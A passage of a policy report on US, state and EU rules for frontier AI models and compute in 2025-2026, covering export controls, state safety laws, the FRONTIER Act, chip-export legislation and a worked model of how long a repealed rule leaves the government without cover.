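Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said it did so at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

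The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made much the same argument in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), calling the review a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". A CNBC report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the government was dictating which organisations could use new models. A White House official replied that it doesn't approve private companies' releases.

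The legal position favours the companies. Just Security argues that the government couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute authorising them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a company has to sue first, and its product may be off the market while it waits for a ruling. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic also rested on export controls, which the government might still be able to use even if a court struck down a permit system.

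OpenAI held back the launch of GPT-5.6 until officials were satisfied, so "licensing" is a fair description of what happened. It is harder to tell whether this became a standing system, because the administration has published neither its criteria nor its decisions. Lack of information doesn't seem to have caused the confrontation over Mythos, since Anthropic had announced the model's abilities itself. A working reporting system would have helped more with a model whose developer had not disclosed its abilities.

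The Center for American Progress notes that Biden's order contained only two main kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies, both minor compared with what the Trump administration has put in place. The Trump administration revoked modest reporting requirements in the name of innovation, and seventeen months later it was restricting individual models.

### The federal testing body

One part of the earlier system, the AI Safety Institute, survived with little interruption. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in November 2023, just after Biden's order, to test advanced models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

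The institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that the two companies have offered models for testing since 2024 and that many other leading developers have joined them. In one way this is better than the revoked duty to report test results, because government staff run their own tests and don't have to rely on what a company chose to look for.

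The agreements are weak because either side can stop. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the earlier ones didn't cover every frontier company or provide for public disclosure of the results. Executive Order 14409 doesn't name CAISI. It gives NIST a consulting role and lets the NSA decide which models are covered. The James Madison Institute would prefer to keep testing at CAISI. It argues that companies could share models a few weeks before release without any new legal authority, and that later administrations would use a regulatory choke point as a political tool.

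### The state laws

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the former federal reporting rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they set a national standard in practice because frontier developers operate in all three states.

California acted first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect at the start of 2026. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would cross the law's threshold of 10^26, because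 the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, also lists transparency reports, whistleblower protections, and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute threshold. It creates an office for AI transparency inside the state's financial regulator. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

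Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins describe it as modelled substantially on the other two laws, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, such a company must publish a framework that covers, among other subjects, how it protects unreleased weights, and must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

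The Illinois law also requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. BIS proposed a similar quarterly schedule in 2024. Since companies often use a model themselves before they release it, a summary could be the first official notice that a powerful new model exists, but only if the company has assessed the risk from using it internally.

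A developer must report an incident within 72 hours, but theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts as an incident only if it results in "death or bodily injury". Copying a frontier model's weights would not by itself meet this part of the definition. The original reporting rules didn't require incident reports.

None of these duties requires advance notice of a particular training run. From 2027, the Illinois law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. Officials can learn from the statement that a company is a frontier developer, but not when it will train its next model. The reports also go to state agencies. Illinois may pass incident reports on to the federal government, but it doesn't have to.

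### The EU's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to replacing advance notice of training. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that the model will. According to the act's recitals, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance.

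The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. The cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier example would reach it in about three days:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds.

Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training compute was twice the European threshold, so the EU duty would apply to models of that size, which the 2023 order did not cover.

Developers of these models must also test them for systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. They must record how much compute and time training took, and give the documentation to the Commission on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

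An American company planning to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to notify the European Commission about a US training run that it doesn't have to report to the US government. The duty depends on the developer placing the model on the European market, so a company that trains a model only for its own use may not have to notify the Commission.

### Federal attempts to override the states

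The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws since before most of them took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the president's executive order of 11 December 2025 as an attempt to win the AI race by "preempting or penalizing" burdensome state regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the firm expected states to challenge any concrete step to implement this one. The order also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a single federal policy that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

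States kept legislating despite the order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois followed the next summer. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own legislative framework and asked lawmakers not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

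Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced a federal alternative on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill came from a 269-page discussion draft that they released in June and then split into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put the 10^26 threshold into federal law and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules. It would also sort developers by size.

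| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish a safety framework; pass a yearly audit; register; report internal-use risks, normally every three months |
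| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures, with reports at least every six months |

The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the Illinois revenue test could miss. The FRONTIER Act would also require a report whenever someone gained unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

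The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The bill would also give the government a power that the 2023 rules lacked. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. Had the bill been law, the government would have had to follow these procedures to pull Mythos on the same basis.

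In return, the original bill would block new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The federal framework and audit duties for large developers would begin at least a year after enactment. If the bill overrode state laws sooner, companies could temporarily face weaker requirements than they do now.

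By December 2026 the bill had not become law, and its authors no longer agreed on the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the bill. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced.

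### Where the large clusters are

The 2023 duty to report computing clusters applied to their owners, but the successor rules in this section apply to developers. A company that installs 200,000 chips and rents out the computing power does not have to disclose their location under these rules, so officials would have to ask its customers.

Registration under the FRONTIER Act would not replace the federal compute reports, because a large developer would have to list its names, offices, major owners and contact people, but not its data centres. The Illinois emergency management agency sets the form of the state's disclosure statement, so it might be able to ask about clusters, though the state law's main duties concern models and their risks. BIS's new monthly reports cover only some chip deliveries to five foreign countries.

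The EU's documentation can be used to estimate a cluster's size indirectly. If a developer records a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, the machines averaged about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second. If they ran at 40% of top speed, their combined top speed was about 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second, or that of roughly 145,000 H100s. But the estimate depends on the assumed 40%, and it doesn't show where the chips are or whether they are all in one place. The Commission would also have to request the documentation.

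Federal officials may learn more through cooperation. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry on data centre security. This could lead companies to share information. The outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act would have access to a very large developer's systems and records, so they might learn where it trains its models. Neither arrangement would produce a list of all large clusters. If the Commerce Secretary used the bill to order a developer to stop a training run, officials would need to know which machines to check, and the registration would not include that information.

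No successor expressly requires companies to report the location and size of their large clusters, as the table shows.

| Measure | Training plans | Test results | Weight security | Cluster location and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting duties (revoked) | Reported to the Commerce Department | Reported, if the company ran tests | Reported | Reported by any owner above the threshold |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | No duty | Officials test cyber capability | No duty | No duty |
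| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | No duty | Officials test models before and after release | No duty | No duty |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No advance notice | Published in summary | Described in a published framework | No duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | No advance notice | Published in summary; internal-use risks sent to the state | Published framework and yearly audit from 2028 | No express duty; the state sets the registration form |
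| EU AI Act | Notice once a developer knows a model will pass 10^25 operations | Documented for the Commission | Developer must protect the model and its infrastructure | No duty, but compute and training time allow a rough estimate of size |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | No advance notice | Published, with outside assessments of the largest developers | Published framework and yearly audit | No duty; registration covers offices, owners and contacts |

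## What makes such rules last

In one week of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two regulations on AI chips, the AI diffusion rule and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The second, which lawyers call the foundry due-diligence rule, set out how chip factories should check what they were making and for whom. Both were interim final rules under the Export Control Reform Act, issued by an administration with days left in office. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule within four months, but it kept the foundry rule and tightened it in November 2026. It also kept the controls on chip sales to China that BIS had introduced in 2022 and 2023, though it later applied them more loosely.

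Political scientists have studied why some policies outlast the governments that made them. Their work suggests looking at a measure's legal form, whether it was already in use, who gains from keeping it, how visible its burdens are, and whether both parties share its aim.

### Legal form

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but presidents leave most orders in place. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change existing orders, reports that presidents later revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%.

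Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a statistical method for finding what affects how long something lasts. She concluded that an order's lifespan depends partly on its fixed features and partly on the political climate, which changes with each president and Congress.

In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected her data and extended it to 2021, for a total of about 6,500 orders. They found that the original data named the wrong revoking president for 65 orders, and that many of the estimated effects changed size or direction depending on the control variables used. The most robust result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. In their own analysis, an order had about an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and a president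 from the opposing party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points.

These averages probably understate the risk that an order signed today will be revoked. President Obama revoked nine of George W. Bush's orders in 2009, and President Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. In January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one document.

Acts of Congress last longer, but they can end too. In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell traced what happened to federal programmes after Congress created them. They argue that a Congress is most likely to cut, change or end a programme when its party make-up differs a lot from that of the Congress that created the programme. The data covered 2,059 programmes set up between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik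 summarised the results on a Niskanen Center podcast. Each year in its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of ending, and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. About 15% of programmes end within twenty years.

An 11% chance of revocation over a four-year term is a little under 3% a year, so executive orders seem to end at perhaps three times the rate of programmes set up by statute. The comparison is very rough, since presidents revoke some orders only because they are obsolete, and a single housekeeping order that Ronald Reagan issued in 1986 accounts for over 360 of the roughly 1,600 revocations in the data.

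Lewis (2002) notes that when the government terminates an agency, it usually transfers the agency's functions to another one. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the commission's remaining work. The November 2026 chip rule fits this pattern, because BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule but moved some of its functions elsewhere. No one has done the same for the federal reports on training runs.

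Legal form helps explain why the reporting duties ended in a day while the diffusion rule stayed on the books for twenty-two months. It doesn't explain why BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule but kept enforcing the foundry rule, since both rules had the same legal form.

### Whether the system was in use

Lowande and Poznansky also argue that some orders last because a successor can't easily reverse their results, such as the sale of public land or the release of secret documents. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders, compared with 30% of the others. Even revoking an order may do little to undo its effects. In 2015 Obama recalled some kinds of military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked the order two years later, but the Defense Department scrapped much of the equipment it got back, and the National Guard in Michigan blew up old armoured vehicles in target practice.

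Compute rules rarely have such permanent effects. A quarterly report leaves a record, but companies file the next one only if the government still requires it. If such rules become entrenched, it is more likely to be because companies have adapted to them. Patashnik argues that policies last longer when they lead firms to make investments that are hard to reverse and that depend on the policy continuing. These investments take time, which is one reason programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade.

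The China controls had been in force for more than two years when Trump returned to office, and the industry had adjusted. BIS tightened them in October 2023 after it learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Nvidia still sells less advanced chips in the region. It earned $2.4 billion from them in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

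Both rules were issued in January 2025, but companies had to comply with the foundry rule by 31 January, eleven days after the inauguration, and with the diffusion rule's main requirements by 15 May. When the administration announced its decision on the diffusion rule, chip factories had been subject to the foundry rule for more than three months, while nobody had yet had to comply with the diffusion rule's main requirements.

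The difference in timing probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Three months of compliance is a short time, and BIS could have suspended the foundry rule with the same press release.

### Who gains from keeping it

Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, follows reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution permits, welfare and government procurement after they became law. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that these reforms are made for the general public, usually without a powerful interest group behind them. Patashnik finds that the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and created a new one. A reform survives if its opponents lose influence or if enough people come to depend on it.

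The paper *Persistent unilateral action* mathematically models the same process for presidents who act without Congress. A group too weak to get a law passed may get what it wants from a friendly president. If the policy strengthens the group, the group may be able to defend it under the next president.

The foundry rule had natural supporters because foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, had asked for something like it. Under the 2023 rules, a foundry had to judge whether a chip exceeded the legal performance limit, but customers could lie about the chip's performance. BIS told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a customer could order a slightly smaller chip and have another firm package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could also prevent the foundry from examining the design.

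BIS's new rule replaced some of this guesswork with a presumption that a chip made with an advanced manufacturing process is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The factory can do so if the chip's designer is on a BIS-approved list or meets set criteria. Otherwise, it can rely on technical checks that include a transistor count, in some cases by an approved packaging company. BIS also required reports on newer customers, which it thought were more likely to divert chips.

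Factories got rules their lawyers could apply, and approved designers gained an advantage over competitors who weren't on the list, so both had some reason to want the rule to stay.

The diffusion rule had few supporters of this kind. Its security standards might eventually have created some, because a company that had paid for guards, assessors and windowless server halls would not have wanted competitors to get the same chips without them. BIS dropped the rule before anyone had spent that money to comply. The reporting duties would not have created such supporters even with more time. AI companies tolerated the duties, but no company would have lost money if they disappeared.

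The government officials who would have used the reports had the most to gain from them, but they work for the president, who decides whether to keep collecting the reports.

Even a measure that offers companies a clear benefit can lose to a better-organised opponent. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to attach the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before suppliers could sell them to China. According to Eastland, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support, and Congress removed it from the bill. Banks said in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting him.

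### How visible the costs are

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that policies are likely to run into trouble when they spread their benefits thinly and impose large, early losses on particular groups. It is hard to build a coalition for public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, for example, because nobody can point to the illness they didn't catch. Compute rules meant as insurance have the same problem. Their main benefit is preventing a disaster or helping the government handle one better, and the disaster might never have happened even without the rules.

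The diffusion rule's burdens were unusually easy to see. Nvidia could estimate the sales it would lose under the caps, and Poland's government could read that its country ranked below Germany. The foundry rule burdened chip designers who weren't on an approved list, and it did so through a technical note to one entry in the export regulations. Fewer people had reason to complain, and their complaints were harder to turn into headlines.

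The reporting duties are evidence that the burden of compliance doesn't generally explain which rules last. BIS estimated that the duties would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, far below any plausible estimate for the diffusion rule, yet they were repealed first. A light burden reduces the number of opponents, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to defend a measure that a president wants to repeal for other reasons.

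### Whether both parties share the aim

Party support at the start is a better guide to whether a rule will last. Patashnik cites a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, which found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed with one party's votes than a law with the same total support from both parties. This is consistent with Lowande and Poznansky's finding that disagreement between presidents is the most reliable predictor of revocation.

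Both parties want to keep the most advanced AI chips away from China. The first Trump administration used export controls against Chinese technology companies, Biden extended them to AI chips, and Morrison Foerster says BIS has expanded the chip controls ever since, "albeit in fits and starts". The foundry rule serves the same aim. The diffusion rule did too, but it also ranked friendly countries, and Republicans and many of those countries disliked the ranking. Most of what BIS kept or brought back from the diffusion rule in November 2026 is aimed at China.

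Agreement on the aim didn't settle how strict the controls would be. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Exporters still needed a licence under the 2022 controls, but BIS became more willing to grant one, so the administration didn't have to repeal the controls.

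Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The figures come from licensing records that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. The Pentagon now classes both Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies. Suppliers had not delivered any of the chips by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

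An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s, they would exceed the cluster threshold in Biden's reporting order by half and provide nearly 200 times the computing power that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence under the November rule. The China controls had survived as law and companies still had to apply for licences, but the government had been ready to approve sales on a scale the controls were originally meant to prevent.

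A reporting duty can also last because both parties share its aim. In December 2020, at the end of Trump's first term, the federal government told agencies to publish inventories of the AI systems they used. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 memorandum under Biden added duties to notify the people affected and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 removed those additions but kept the inventories, which had by then lasted through two changes of party in the White House.

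The inventories bind agencies, so they are easier to keep than reporting requirements for private companies. Still, their survival suggests that Trump's officials had no general objection to reporting, and that a measure is helped if each party can regard it as partly its own. That isn't enough to make a measure last, because BIS never finished the identity checks for cloud customers that Trump himself had ordered in 2021.

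| Measure | Legal form | In use in January 2025? | Organised supporters | Shared aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Executive order and draft rule | One survey answered | None outside government | Little sign of it | Revoked on the first day |
| AI diffusion rule | Interim final rule | No, compliance due in May | Few | Only for the parts aimed at China | Unenforced, then mostly repealed |
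| Foundry rule | Interim final rule | Compliance due that month | Some chip factories and approved designers | Yes | Kept and tightened |
| China chip controls | Interim final rules | Yes, since 2022 | Security officials and members of Congress | Yes | Kept, with looser licensing from December 2025 |

Four cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since the two rules that survived had nearly all the advantages. A shared aim looks the most important, because it also explains which parts of the diffusion rule came back. It is harder to judge whether already being in use helps a rule last. The best test would be a compute rule that companies had followed for years and that the new president disliked, but the United States had none in January 2025.

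### Why export rules are quick to make and quick to undo

For most regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a draft, take comments, consider them, and normally wait 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export rules from these steps, so BIS could publish the foundry rule on 16 January 2025, make it effective the same day and require compliance fifteen days later. BIS had good reason to move quickly, because a long comment period would give buyers time to stockpile chips.

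The reporting regulation was based on the Defense Production Act, which generally requires at least 30 days of public comment. BIS proposed the regulation four months before issuing the diffusion rule, but only the diffusion rule became law before Biden left office.

The exemption also makes repeal easier. An administration that wants to end an ordinary regulation must usually repeat the drafting and comment process, and anyone harmed by the repeal can ask a court to strike it down as poorly reasoned. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from ending a programme that protected people who had come to the country illegally as children, because officials had failed to consider important consequences. The Export Control Reform Act also excludes this kind of review. A company can still argue in court that BIS has exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution,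 but those arguments are of little use to someone trying to save a rule that BIS has decided to drop.

Even if a court could have reviewed the repeal, that might not have helped the diffusion rule, because for most of the time the rule existed, BIS had not repealed it. BIS instead stopped enforcing it, and courts rarely order an agency to pursue violators, whichever statute applies.

Changing the licensing policy is easier still, as the H200 decision shows. BIS can leave every threshold in place and approve applications it used to refuse. The public may not see the results for months, since BIS doesn't normally publish individual licences. Mast released the H200 records half a year after the approvals.

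### Writing the controls into statute

Supporters of tighter chip controls have turned to Congress, which can make rules that BIS cannot repeal. They are using the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their versions by the middle of October. The House version had no chip provisions comparable to the Senate committee's, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), so negotiators had to decide whether to add them to the final text.

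They were close to doing so in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the package. He was the last leader whose approval was needed. Eastland's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, and the White House could still ask for changes.

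| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of the most advanced chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
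| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on chip-making equipment, and extend US controls to their companies if they don't | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment | Passed the House in January 2026, not law |

The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed a good deal since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. As introduced, it would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, so that Congress could block them by joint resolution. That check would have been weak, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress would usually have needed two-thirds of both chambers to stop a licence he wanted to grant.

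The later version bans sales outright, but accounts differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft with a permanent ban. Eastland reports that the bill would block chips of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, for at least 18 months. If Congress enacted an 18-month ban in December 2026 and didn't extend it, the ban would restrain only this administration, because it would end in June 2028, before the next presidential election.

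A ban at the Blackwell level would also leave the H200 decision in place. Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, so the bill would mostly turn his current policy into law. Congress finds it easiest to legislate where the president already agrees. The law would become valuable if he or a successor changed his mind.

The Chip Security Act would do more to restore lost visibility. The diffusion rule would have required approved operators to show where their chips were, and the November rule has no general equivalent. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track the location of its processors for US government audits. An industry that has already installed such software has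 less reason to oppose a law requiring it. However, the bill covers chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't give the government information about clusters in the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act, which would strengthen BIS's disputed authority over rented computing power, is not among the three bills that negotiators cleared. The remote access provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act may also strengthen that authority somewhat, depending on the final wording.

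### The new Congress

If the defence bill fails or drops the chip provisions, the Congress elected in November will take up the matter in January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip licences, and that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

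These majorities can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need up to 31 more in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Chip controls on China might attract that many Republicans. A law requiring American developers to report their clusters and training runs has no comparable record of bipartisan votes.

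A law, once passed, would also be hard to repeal, because its opponents would need the agreement of a Democratic House and Senate to do so before January 2029. BIS, by contrast, could withdraw the November rule at any time without Congress.

### Slow laws and unenforced ones

One argument against relying on statute is that Congress acts slowly or not at all. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it still wasn't law ten months later, when BIS dealt with much of the same problem by regulation. The GAIN AI Act failed. Bills can also be weakened during negotiations. The MATCH Act would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but the version that negotiators cleared only requires them to ask for permission.

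Delay is a bigger problem for rules about technology. BIS needed a year to find and close the gap in its 2022 chip thresholds. If Congress had written those thresholds into law, it would have had to pass another law to close the gap. Congress can avoid this by letting an agency set the thresholds, but then the next administration can change them.

Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that a president will enforce it. In April 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted for a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later, on the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He extended the delay repeatedly, and the app stayed in use.

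Neglect is a more common problem than open refusal. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that found public records of agencies carrying out fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record, so the true share could be higher. The Chip Security Act would face the same risk because it directs the Commerce Department to create a tracking requirement. The department would have to write the rule, decide which technology was good enough and check that companies used it. BIS has already left two draft AI rules unfinished.

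Statute still has advantages over regulation. Congress can set deadlines and fund staff for a particular task, and its committees can question officials who miss the deadlines. A company that breaks a law while it isn't being enforced also risks being penalised by a later administration. The diffusion rule carried some of that risk too, but BIS could remove the risk by repealing the rule, whereas a president can't repeal a statute without Congress. State laws offer another protection because a president can't revoke them and state officials enforce them.

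Putting a measure into statute therefore helps most when it already has some support in both parties and an agency willing to run it. The chip bills have support in both parties, and BIS has at least the licensing staff. The federal reporting requirement for American training runs and clusters had neither a bipartisan coalition nor an established office when Trump revoked it. A law that only restored the requirement would create neither.

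## What a lapse does to the value of insurance

A rule is more likely to survive an election if it has support in both parties and an agency willing to run it. Its value as insurance depends on the probability that it is operating when it is needed. That probability depends partly on how long a repealed rule is gone and how much of it is restored.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each presidential election has a 0.5 chance of changing the party in the White House, and that a new party repeals a given compute measure with probability 0.8. The chance that an election leads to repeal is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the measure survives one election with probability 0.6. If repeal is permanent and the elections are independent, it survives two with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

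Now suppose that a full replacement always arrives 18 months into the new term. BIS took that long to replace the diffusion rule after it announced that it wouldn't enforce it. A 48-month term that begins with a repeal then has cover for its last 30 months, or 62.5% of the time. The expected share of the term with cover is

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.85.

If repeal were permanent, the measure would reach 0.85 only if the probability of repeal after a change of party fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Reliably replacing repealed rules would therefore be worth as much as that reduction in the probability of repeal.

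Both inputs are debatable. The White House changed party at five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024, which suggests that the chance of a change is above 0.5. The 0.8 is for a measure that the incoming party dislikes, and studies of repeal put the risk for an average executive order far lower.

### Why 18 months understates the gap

The figure of 0.85 holds only if the replacement provides as much cover as the old rule. If it provides only a fraction *f* of that cover, the expected cover is 0.60 + 0.25*f*, or about 0.73 when *f* is one half.

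Even that average is too optimistic, because a government in trouble needs a particular function. An official who wanted to limit the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad had to wait until November 2026 for the remote access rule. Regular counts of the chips in large American data centres had still not begun in December, and nobody had set a start date. For an official who needed those counts, *f* is zero and the expected cover is 0.60, the same as if repeal were permanent.

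The 18-month count also starts too late, because the diffusion rule wasn't yet operating when President Trump took office. The gap was 22 months when measured from the inauguration.

If officials also need a year of reports to tell unusual ones from ordinary ones, a reporting system that starts 18 months into the term won't be fully useful until month 30.

| Assumption about the replacement | Expected share of the term with cover |
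|---|---|
| Does all the old work, after 18 months | 0.85 |
| Does all the old work, after 22 months | 0.82 |
| Does all the old work, but only becomes useful after 30 months | 0.75 |
| Does half the old work, after 18 months | 0.73 |
| Never arrives | 0.60 |

These figures treat a need as equally likely in every month, but the danger may grow as AI improves. If the monthly chance of a need rose steadily from zero through the term, the first 18 months would contain only (18 ÷ 48)² = 14% of the risk, and the first row of the table would rise to 0.94. An early gap would then do fairly little harm, provided that the government could later make up for whatever it missed.

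### A lapse measured against AI progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities with a "time horizon". This is how long a task would take a human expert if METR predicts that an AI agent would succeed at it half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. METR added o3 to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in April 2025, a month before BIS dropped the diffusion rule. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

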